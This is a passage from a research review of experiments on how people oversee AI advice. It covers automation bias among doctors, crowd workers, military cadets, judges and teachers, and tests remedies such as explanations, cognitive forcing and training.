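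Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, and these unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the first block, participants would have done better by copying the AI. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided answers.

Deciding before seeing the advice, a form of cognitive forcing, did not improve performance overall, though Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

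In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could have scored perfectly by choosing the opposite of its advice. Very few seem to have suspected this. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who decided first, confidence in their unaided answers had dropped by the third block, though those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not drop clearly until the fourth block.

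Doubting oneself is reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings and believes that the AI is right about 96%. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 22% of the time:

doctor right, AI wrong = 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032

doctor wrong, AI right = 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192

When the doctor and the AI disagree, the AI is six times as likely to be right. But if the AI is always wrong, this doctor will disagree with it on about eight of every ten recordings instead of about two, so the number of disagreements reveals the fault even though no single one does. A busy doctor is unlikely to keep count, but a hospital could do so automatically if doctors recorded their own answers. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect a malfunction.

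The decline in the experiment was faster and more complete than most real faults would be. As an extra warning sign, the last block also paired sounds with visual displays from different recordings, so it is uncertain how much of the final result was due to the wrong advice alone. The mismatch probably did not make the recordings much harder to judge, since unaided accuracy did not fall significantly.

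Those participants had little to go on except their own disagreements with the AI, but physicians who received feedback also struggled in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). An AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as either very sensitive or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated a series of these patients and saw the results, which showed that both groups responded equally well. They had difficulty learning this when the AI's classification suggested otherwise.

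*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians, recruited through an online panel, accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 written cases. After each case, they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

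Those rates allow a rough calculation of when such reviewers would be useful. If every rejection led to the right answer, the break-even error rate would be:

0.165 ÷ (0.165 + 0.50) = about 25%

These reviewers remove far more errors than they add when the system is wrong half of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time, they would add more than they remove, unless they became less likely to reject its advice. The calculation is approximate, partly because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

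Participants also gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than right ones, but often accepted the wrong ones anyway. A hospital would therefore get more reassuring results from asking staff how much they trusted each output than from checking what they did with it.

### What clinical experience changes

Experienced clinicians generally rely less on AI advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which can lead to unnecessary tests. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years in the job moved less towards the AI's estimate, though the difference was modest.

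Doctors can rely less on an AI without being better at recognising its mistakes. In the study of ear diseases, otology professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. But when the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Across all the clinicians, the final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's different answer. In signal detection terms, experience may increase a doctor's willingness to override the AI more than it increases sensitivity, the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

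Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference, but their sample could easily have missed an effect, since only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced physicians and few worked in cardiology. Another possible explanation is that years of practice matter less than knowledge of the particular task. In *Do as AI say*, physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, but those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. Whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or another person made little difference, so some of what looks like automation bias in medicine may be a general readiness to accept advice.

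### Why dermatologists resisted wrong advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions with AI advice. By contrast, these dermatologists relied little on the AI, and they relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

Küper and colleagues measured relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately. The first is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. The second is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Suppose a dermatologist is wrong about ten lesions that the AI gets right, and changes her mind about three. Her relative AI reliance is 30%. If she is right about ten others that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her answer for nine, her relative self-reliance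 is 90%. She would show little automation bias but would reject most of the advice that could have corrected her mistakes. A hospital would want an overseer to score high on both measures.

Specialist knowledge may partly explain the dermatologists' resistance. In an earlier experiment, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners did a similar task. Correct AI advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with the diagnosis. Those who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the finding that task expertise protects people. Specialism cannot be the whole explanation, because Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists were also specialists, and they gave the wrong rating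 for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

Checking may also have been easier for the dermatologists. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a clinician can easily inspect, and least when checking a conclusion takes as much reasoning as reaching it. A dermatologist can look at a lesion again in a few seconds, while a physician who doubts ChatGPT's diagnosis has to work through the whole case. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, though it fits the theory that people skip checks that take too much effort. The effect of easier checking is also hard to separate from that of specialist knowledge. The general practitioners could look at the skin lesions again just as quickly, but a second look is of little use to someone who does not know what to look for.

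How often the AI is wrong seems to explain less. The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammography experiment, in half of the cases for the physicians given flawed ChatGPT advice, and in half of the heart recordings overall. Participants in all three experiments still followed many of the errors, although error rates this high should make people wary. The order of the errors may matter more than their number. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and the heart-sound AI got nine of its first ten answers right. Participants might have resisted the advice much more if the AI had made an obvious mistake on its first case.

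Some of the remaining difference could come from how researchers present the AI and count its effects. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, which gave them a reason to think they were wrong when they disagreed with it. Küper and colleagues' measures, like those in the pathology experiment, count people who abandon a correct answer. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating, including those a radiologist would have given without advice, so their figures were bound to look worse. Giving a first answer might also make people more committed to it, but participants who decided first in the heart-sound experiment were no better protected from wrong advice. Testing dermatologists and general practitioners on the same lesions, with the same errors in the same order, would show how much of the difference is due to specialism.

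## Experiments on public, hiring, grading and military decisions

Clinicians who check an AI's output usually know the task well, but overseers in offices, schools and armies vary much more in how well they know theirs. Researchers often recruit members of the public online to stand in for these overseers, which allows larger experiments than most in medicine. Some of these experiments also test whether people respond differently to the same kind of output depending on whom it concerns.

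### When rejecting an output takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. This is the annotation experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors, such as a number from the wrong year or a mistyped digit.

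All participants could accept a figure with one click. Half could also reject a figure with one click, while the other half had to find the correct value and type it in. The second group accepted more of the wrong figures, as predicted by the theory that people avoid checks that take effort, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the group that only had to click, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the amount of evidence people wanted before overriding the AI, without making them worse at the task.

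Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, and four of the seven figures were wrong. Most systems in use are right far more often. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the fall in needless rejections would prevent more mistakes and the rise in missed errors would add fewer. Requiring staff to supply a correction might then reduce an office's total mistakes, though more of those mistakes would be wrong outputs that somebody had approved. To avoid this, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct them, so that nobody saves work by accepting an error.

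A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical among them accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. But someone who rejected all seven figures without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted them all. The unusual mix of right and wrong figures therefore favoured suspicion, which could easily lower accuracy with a system that is rarely wrong.

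Lack of knowledge limited the participants at least as much as lack of effort. They caught 82% of mistyped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. This may be why a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, whereas higher pay reduced reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The bonus was also only £0.75, and participants may not have expected to win it.

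It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This counts against the idea that early mistakes make people more careful, although people would have to notice the mistakes first. Since everyone saw the AI's figures, the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made without them.

### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Military officers train to make decisions under pressure, which might make them better overseers than crowd workers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task three years earlier. The members of the public came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

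Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They counted switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias, but only in the easier rounds, because in harder ones part of the aircraft could be hidden and participants had no way to check the advice.

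| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. About half of those rounds had right advice, so there was no wrong answer to follow. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Both rates roughly doubled, and the public was still about twice as likely as the cadets to switch to a wrong answer. These rates still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and couldn't switch to it, so the rates among people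 who started out right must have been higher.

The test of algorithm aversion is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues counted aversion whenever someone didn't switch answers after correct advice, and found almost the same rate among cadets and civilians. But the count appears to include people who already agreed with the advice. If cadets received correct advice in about half of their 516 rounds, or 258, then the 229 cases of "aversion" would make up 89% of those rounds. Cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in most of those rounds they probably had nothing to change. The similar rates therefore don't show that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to take good advice, or that rejecting good advice was more common than following bad advice.

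The practice scores also complicate the comparison of automation bias. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a large difference in skill.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets. That may be true, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. There is better evidence that cadets considered how reliable the advice was likely to be. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two.

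The experiment could detect only commission errors, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. It therefore can't show how often they would overlook an aircraft that a targeting system had failed to flag. Wrongly rejecting a system's output can also be dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

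### Risk scores and the defendant's race

An overseer in a court or a public office has to be fair as well as accurate. Green and Chen (2019) studied this problem in *Disparate Interactions*. They asked 554 crowd workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. Each participant assessed 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew, and earned more for accurate estimates. One group also saw a computer-generated risk score.

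The score used each defendant's age, alleged offence and record, but not their race. Participants saw the defendant's race, as a judge would, and used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their estimates 25.9% more for Black defendants. For example, if a high score raised the estimate for a white defendant by 10 percentage points, it would raise that for a comparable Black defendant by about 12.6 points. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to give an estimate above the score when the defendant was Black.

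A court could therefore use a score that leaves out race and still make racially unequal decisions because of how people respond to the score. An audit of the score alone would miss this. Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to its actual accuracy and fairness, and participants who were more confident in their own performance tended to do worse. Even when shown the score, participants made less accurate predictions than the score did.

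Better predictions would not necessarily have led to better decisions. A judge has to weigh the risk of releasing somebody against the harm of detaining them, and a risk score may change how much weight the judge gives to each. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested for this effect with 2,140 members of the public, who made hypothetical decisions about pretrial release or government home improvement loans.

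The researchers separated each person's estimate of the risk from their decision. Seeing a score changed people's decisions even when their estimates were the same. In the loan task, people who had seen a score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk. For example, among people who thought an applicant had a 30% chance of failing to repay, those who had seen a score were less likely to approve the loan. This caution reduced government lending by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, people who had seen a score were more sensitive to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%.

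The second effect is small, but this kind of influence is hard for an overseer to resist or an auditor to detect. The score can be accurate and the overseer can understand it correctly, so there is no wrong output to override. The overseer's mistake, if it is one, is giving too much weight to the one consideration that comes with a number. If legislators want officials to accept some risk to help poorer applicants, a risk score might make the policy stricter without anyone deciding that it should be.

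Judges may respond to scores differently from laypeople, but Green and Chen also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. The result can't show whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or how much importance they gave to risk.

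None of these experiments tested recruiters, but the same problem can arise in hiring. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen cite research on American "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants whether they have a criminal record. The policies were meant to reduce racial inequality but increased discrimination, because employers without that information fell back on stereotypes and overestimated how many Black applicants had records.

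Reviewing an AI's shortlist could have a similar effect. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 50 qualified applicants from each of two equally large groups. Recruiters review the rejections and reinstate 20 people from one group but only 10 from the other. That leaves 30 people from the first group and 40 from the second who have wrongly lost an interview. The review helps both groups but creates an inequality that was not in the tool's decisions. An employer would find it only by comparing overrides across groups.

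### Why teachers let harsh marks stand

People may also respond differently to a wrong output depending on whom it favours. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to review the same mark, 5 out of 10, on the same pupil's work. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

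The mark was always wrong, and a list showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark. The outcome, which Goulas and colleagues call the "grading fairness gap", was its distance from the fair mark:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

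A teacher who raised the harsh mark from 5 to 7 would have a gap of 1. The name is slightly misleading, because the gap measures how far a single mark is from the correct one, not a difference between groups of pupils.

| | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

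For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. This is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by the average gap under the human label. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The AI label lowered the pupil's mark by between a fifth and a third of a point out of ten. This is small for one exercise, but it could matter to a pupil near a pass mark, and it would add up if the AI was regularly too strict.

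For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. A combined analysis confirmed that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones, so teachers were not simply more willing to accept any mark from the AI. If the same thing happened in a benefits office, staff would correct an AI's overpayments as readily as a colleague's, but would correct its underpayments less often. Claimants would lose money, and an office that checked only for overpayments would not notice.

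Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and so had more confidence in the AI when it was strict. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers asked teachers for their opinions of the grader only after they had given their marks, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions.

The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain because some confidence intervals overlap. Still, the results give schools little reason to assume that the staff keenest on technology will be the best at checking it. Beck and colleagues likewise found that people with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures.

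Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial to investigate whether AI marking widens the gaps between groups of pupils. In the trial, teachers mark identical work under different pupils' names, with and without help from an AI.

### Do crowd workers exaggerate the problem?

Many studies of automation bias use crowd workers, who have no expertise in the task and lose nothing if they get it wrong. They also have a reason to hurry, since finishing sooner leaves time for more paid tasks. If these conditions explain why they follow wrong outputs, employers with trained staff have less reason to worry.

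Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and found some support for this objection. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The two sets had very different participants and tasks.

| Participants and task | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
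|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise | 5 | 0 |
| People with expertise, on tasks outside their normal work | 2 | 0 |
| People with expertise, on tasks like their normal work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The counts are approximate because the first column adds up to ten instead of nine and the review lists one study twice. But every study that found no automation bias tested experts on realistic tasks, including one in which child-welfare staff decided which reports to investigate.

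But the studies differed in more than their participants. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies that found automation bias asked for predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which are hard for anyone to check. Small studies of experts can also miss an effect that exists. And experts do follow wrong outputs in their own field, as the experiments with radiologists found. The Greek teachers were professionals doing a familiar task with the correct answers marked for them, and on average they still left about half of a three-mark error in place, whoever had supposedly made it.

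The crowd workers may also have tried harder than the objection implies. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, they spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, and offering a bonus did not improve their accuracy. Green and Chen paid participants for accurate predictions, but participants still used the scores differently for Black and white defendants. Green and Chen also argue that laypeople's behavior is a reasonable guide to that of professionals, because judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases, and financial professionals show some of them more strongly than the public.

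A fair test would give experts and laypeople the same task. The West Point study came close, and members of the public followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets. This suggests experiments on the public can considerably overstate how often trained people follow wrong advice, although the cadets were still students and had never had to identify an enemy aircraft in combat. Lack of expertise therefore seems to explain part of the problem. It is harder to say how much the lack of stakes explains, because nothing serious depended on the cadets' or teachers' answers either.

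### From an experiment to a working week

Some of the influence that these experiments attribute to AI may come from receiving any advice at all. Neither the cadets nor the public switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Teachers left about half of the same error uncorrected when it supposedly came from a colleague, and the AI label added a smaller amount to the uncorrected part. This agrees with the results for physicians in *Do as AI say*. Replacing an AI adviser with a human one may therefore not make staff much more critical. But an AI can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, so even a modest tendency to accept its advice may do more damage.

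The direction of the main effects is fairly well established. Wrong advice leads some people to give up right answers, extra work discourages corrections, and people can apply the same score differently to different groups. The size of each effect depends heavily on the experiment. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as was every mark in the grading study. If an office instead received 10,000 AI recommendations a year and 2% were wrong, staff who switched to wrong advice as often as the cadets or the public did would do so in about 17 to 36 of those 200 cases. The number could be much higher, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

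The participants also worked for only minutes. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each teacher reviewed a single mark. Beck and colleagues think that having to supply corrections might become more of a burden during a longer task, which would lead people to let more errors through. But an employee may learn where a particular system goes wrong, hear from the people affected, or have to explain a bad decision to a manager. The experiments left out the tedium of the job and the chance to learn from it, so they can't show whether an experienced overseer would do better or worse than the participants.

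## Experiments on remedies: explanations, deciding first, training and accountability

Designers and employers have tried to stop overseers from following wrong outputs by adding explanations, making people decide before they see the output, training them, warning them or holding them to account. A good remedy leads people to reject more wrong outputs (a higher hit rate, in signal detection terms) without rejecting more right ones (a higher false-alarm rate).

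If a remedy improves one rate but worsens the other, the break-even calculation for overseers applies to it too. Suppose a new screen leads officers to catch 20 more of every 100 wrong outputs and to reject 2 more of every 100 right ones. For yes/no decisions, the screen reduces total mistakes only if the system is wrong in more than about 9% of cases (2 ÷ 22).

### Whether people and AI do better together

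A tougher standard requires a person with an AI to do better than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

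People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as they do in most oversight. Relative skill mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same interface and equally accurate AI systems.

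| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In one analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an employer may gain more from choosing skilled overseers than from redesigning the screen.

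The same researchers later repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they covered 420 papers and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance on its own, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage.

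In the newer analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because if an AI is much better than its users, explanations that led them to accept every answer would also produce a large gain. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, for example when software compares bank details across claims and an officer interviews the claimant. Both findings are exploratory, since the studies differed in many other ways.

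### Explanations that persuade

An explanation usually shows which evidence supports the system's answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and gave its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted phrases that supported the AI's label (for reviews) or an argument of one or two sentences (for logic questions). About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

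On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation made no significant difference overall (88%), but it made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects on logic questions.

These explanations can mislead because they show only the evidence for the AI's answer. For example, a review may criticize a book for three paragraphs but praise its cover. If the AI wrongly labels the review positive, the explanation will highlight the praise and none of the criticism.

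On book reviews, by contrast, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of its mistakes on the reviews were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried giving evidence for both labels whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. With beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw phrases highlighted by experts found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A provider that tested its screen by asking users' opinions would probably choose the explanations, even though they did not make decisions more accurate.

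### Explanations that make checking easier

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped only when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. The hardest mazes measured 50 by 50 squares and had four possible exits. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its wrong routes always passed through a wall, so participants could catch an error by following the highlighted route instead of solving the maze.

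Other participants saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right"). The directions contained the same fault, but people had to trace them through the maze to find it. They accepted as many wrong exits as people who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

The highlighted routes worked because Vasconcelos and colleagues had given every wrong answer a visible fault. Explanations of real systems often reveal no such fault. A benefits officer could quickly check the explanation "this bank account also appears on another claim", but "the claimant's age and postcode raised the score" would not help the officer find out whether this claimant was honest, even if it described the model accurately. Differences between tasks may explain many of the contradictory findings on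 explanations, and Ziadeh and Knoche complain that studies often describe their tasks poorly and rarely test the intended users.

### Showing overseers a system's bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that showed whether an AI was biased against Black or white people, and which facts about a person contributed to the bias. They asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles drew on real criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with both advice and the chart. The researchers simulated the advice, which was right half the time.

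The researchers measured racial bias as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates. The average difference was 26.6 percentage points when people worked alone and 11.1 with the chart. But participants made only 8 decisions alone and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. The last column of the table gives the average difference to expect from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, which is close to participants' accuracy in all three conditions.

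| Condition | Decisions | Reported difference by race | Reported difference by sex | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | about 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | about 19 points |
| With advice and the chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | about 14 points |

Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as the reported ones, so the improvement may not be due to the chart. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests otherwise. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition.

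The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (57% with it, 59% without) or how accurate they were overall. Participants found the system harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without.

### Deciding before accepting the output

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept an output. A system can ask for the user's own answer first, hide its suggestion until the user requests it, or make the user wait. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested all three designs with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. The table shows what happened when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

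| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | no suggestion to follow | 49% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people did better with cognitive forcing than without it, but still much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that cognitive forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right.

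On these rough figures, cognitive forcing gained 19 correct answers for every 100 wrong suggestions and lost 5 for every 100 correct suggestions. It would add mistakes overall if the system were wrong less than about 21% of the time. Many systems in use are wrong less often than that, though people might respond differently to them.

Participants rated the system as more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5) than without it (2.64), but did not find the task harder. People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so user approval is again a poor guide to whether a design works. Deciding first also did not help clinicians overall in the heart-sound experiment.

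The kind of thinking a design requires also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to look for the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the exercises seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless found the exercise about changing a step more helpful. A benefits office could adapt the assumptions exercise by asking officers what would have to be true for a fraud flag to be right.

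### Confidence scores and self-confidence

A confidence score could help overseers decide which outputs to check. In one experiment, people who saw the scores did well on beer reviews, but everyone who saw the AI's recommendation also saw its score, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed. The researchers had to correct the scores beforehand because the original ones did not match how often the model was right.

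Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar idea for chatbots. They asked 400 crowd workers to answer LSAT questions and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone and then again with advice from GPT-4o, half of which was wrong by design. For some participants, the screen highlighted words that the model had generated with low probability. Of the three remedies tested, highlighting had the least effect on how people used the advice. One likely reason is that a low-probability word does not always belong to a doubtful claim. A model may split the probability between "so" and "therefore" in a sound argument, or assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

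People's confidence in their own judgement also affects how they use advice. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to predict from short company summaries whether share prices would rise or fall. Participants then saw an AI's prediction. When it contradicted theirs, they switched in 23% of the cases where they had felt confident and 42% of those where they had not. They also switched more often if the researchers had described the AI as 80% accurate (36%) rather than 51% accurate (27%).

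Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that adjusting people's confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%. This is an upper limit that assumes perfect control over people's confidence, and the researchers did not test a way to achieve that control. The method would have to raise people's confidence when the AI was wrong and lower it when the AI was right, but a system that could distinguish these cases could correct its own answer instead.

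They suggest changing the tone of the text people read, because tone was associated with confidence. In a benefits office, this would mean rewriting the evidence to influence an officer who is supposed to judge it independently.

### Practice with errors

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, expected people to use an AI's advice better after practice at finding its errors. They asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The AI was right about 8 of the 10 reviews in each of two rounds, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Between the rounds, about three-quarters of the participants practised on eight more reviews. These participants judged whether the AI's advice was correct, adjusted its highlighting of suspicious words and received immediate feedback.

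| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with AI advice | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

The practice did not make people better at resisting wrong advice, and afterwards they relied less on correct advice. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%. Tiredness may explain some of the decline, because the session took 51 minutes on average and the researchers found no significant difference between people who practised and those who did not.

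The practice may also have made the AI look worse than it was, because its advice was wrong in half of those eight cases. Participants already underestimated it, guessing that it had been right about six of the first ten reviews. Employers face a similar problem, because staff need to see many errors to learn to recognise them but may then conclude that errors are common. Telling staff the system's true error rate before the exercise might help, though He and colleagues did not test this.

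### Whether warnings work

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, so it matters whether a warning changes what people do. Bo and colleagues came close to testing this by adding a line to GPT-4o's advice that began "Remember to verify this information". They judged the effect with a ratio, using only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

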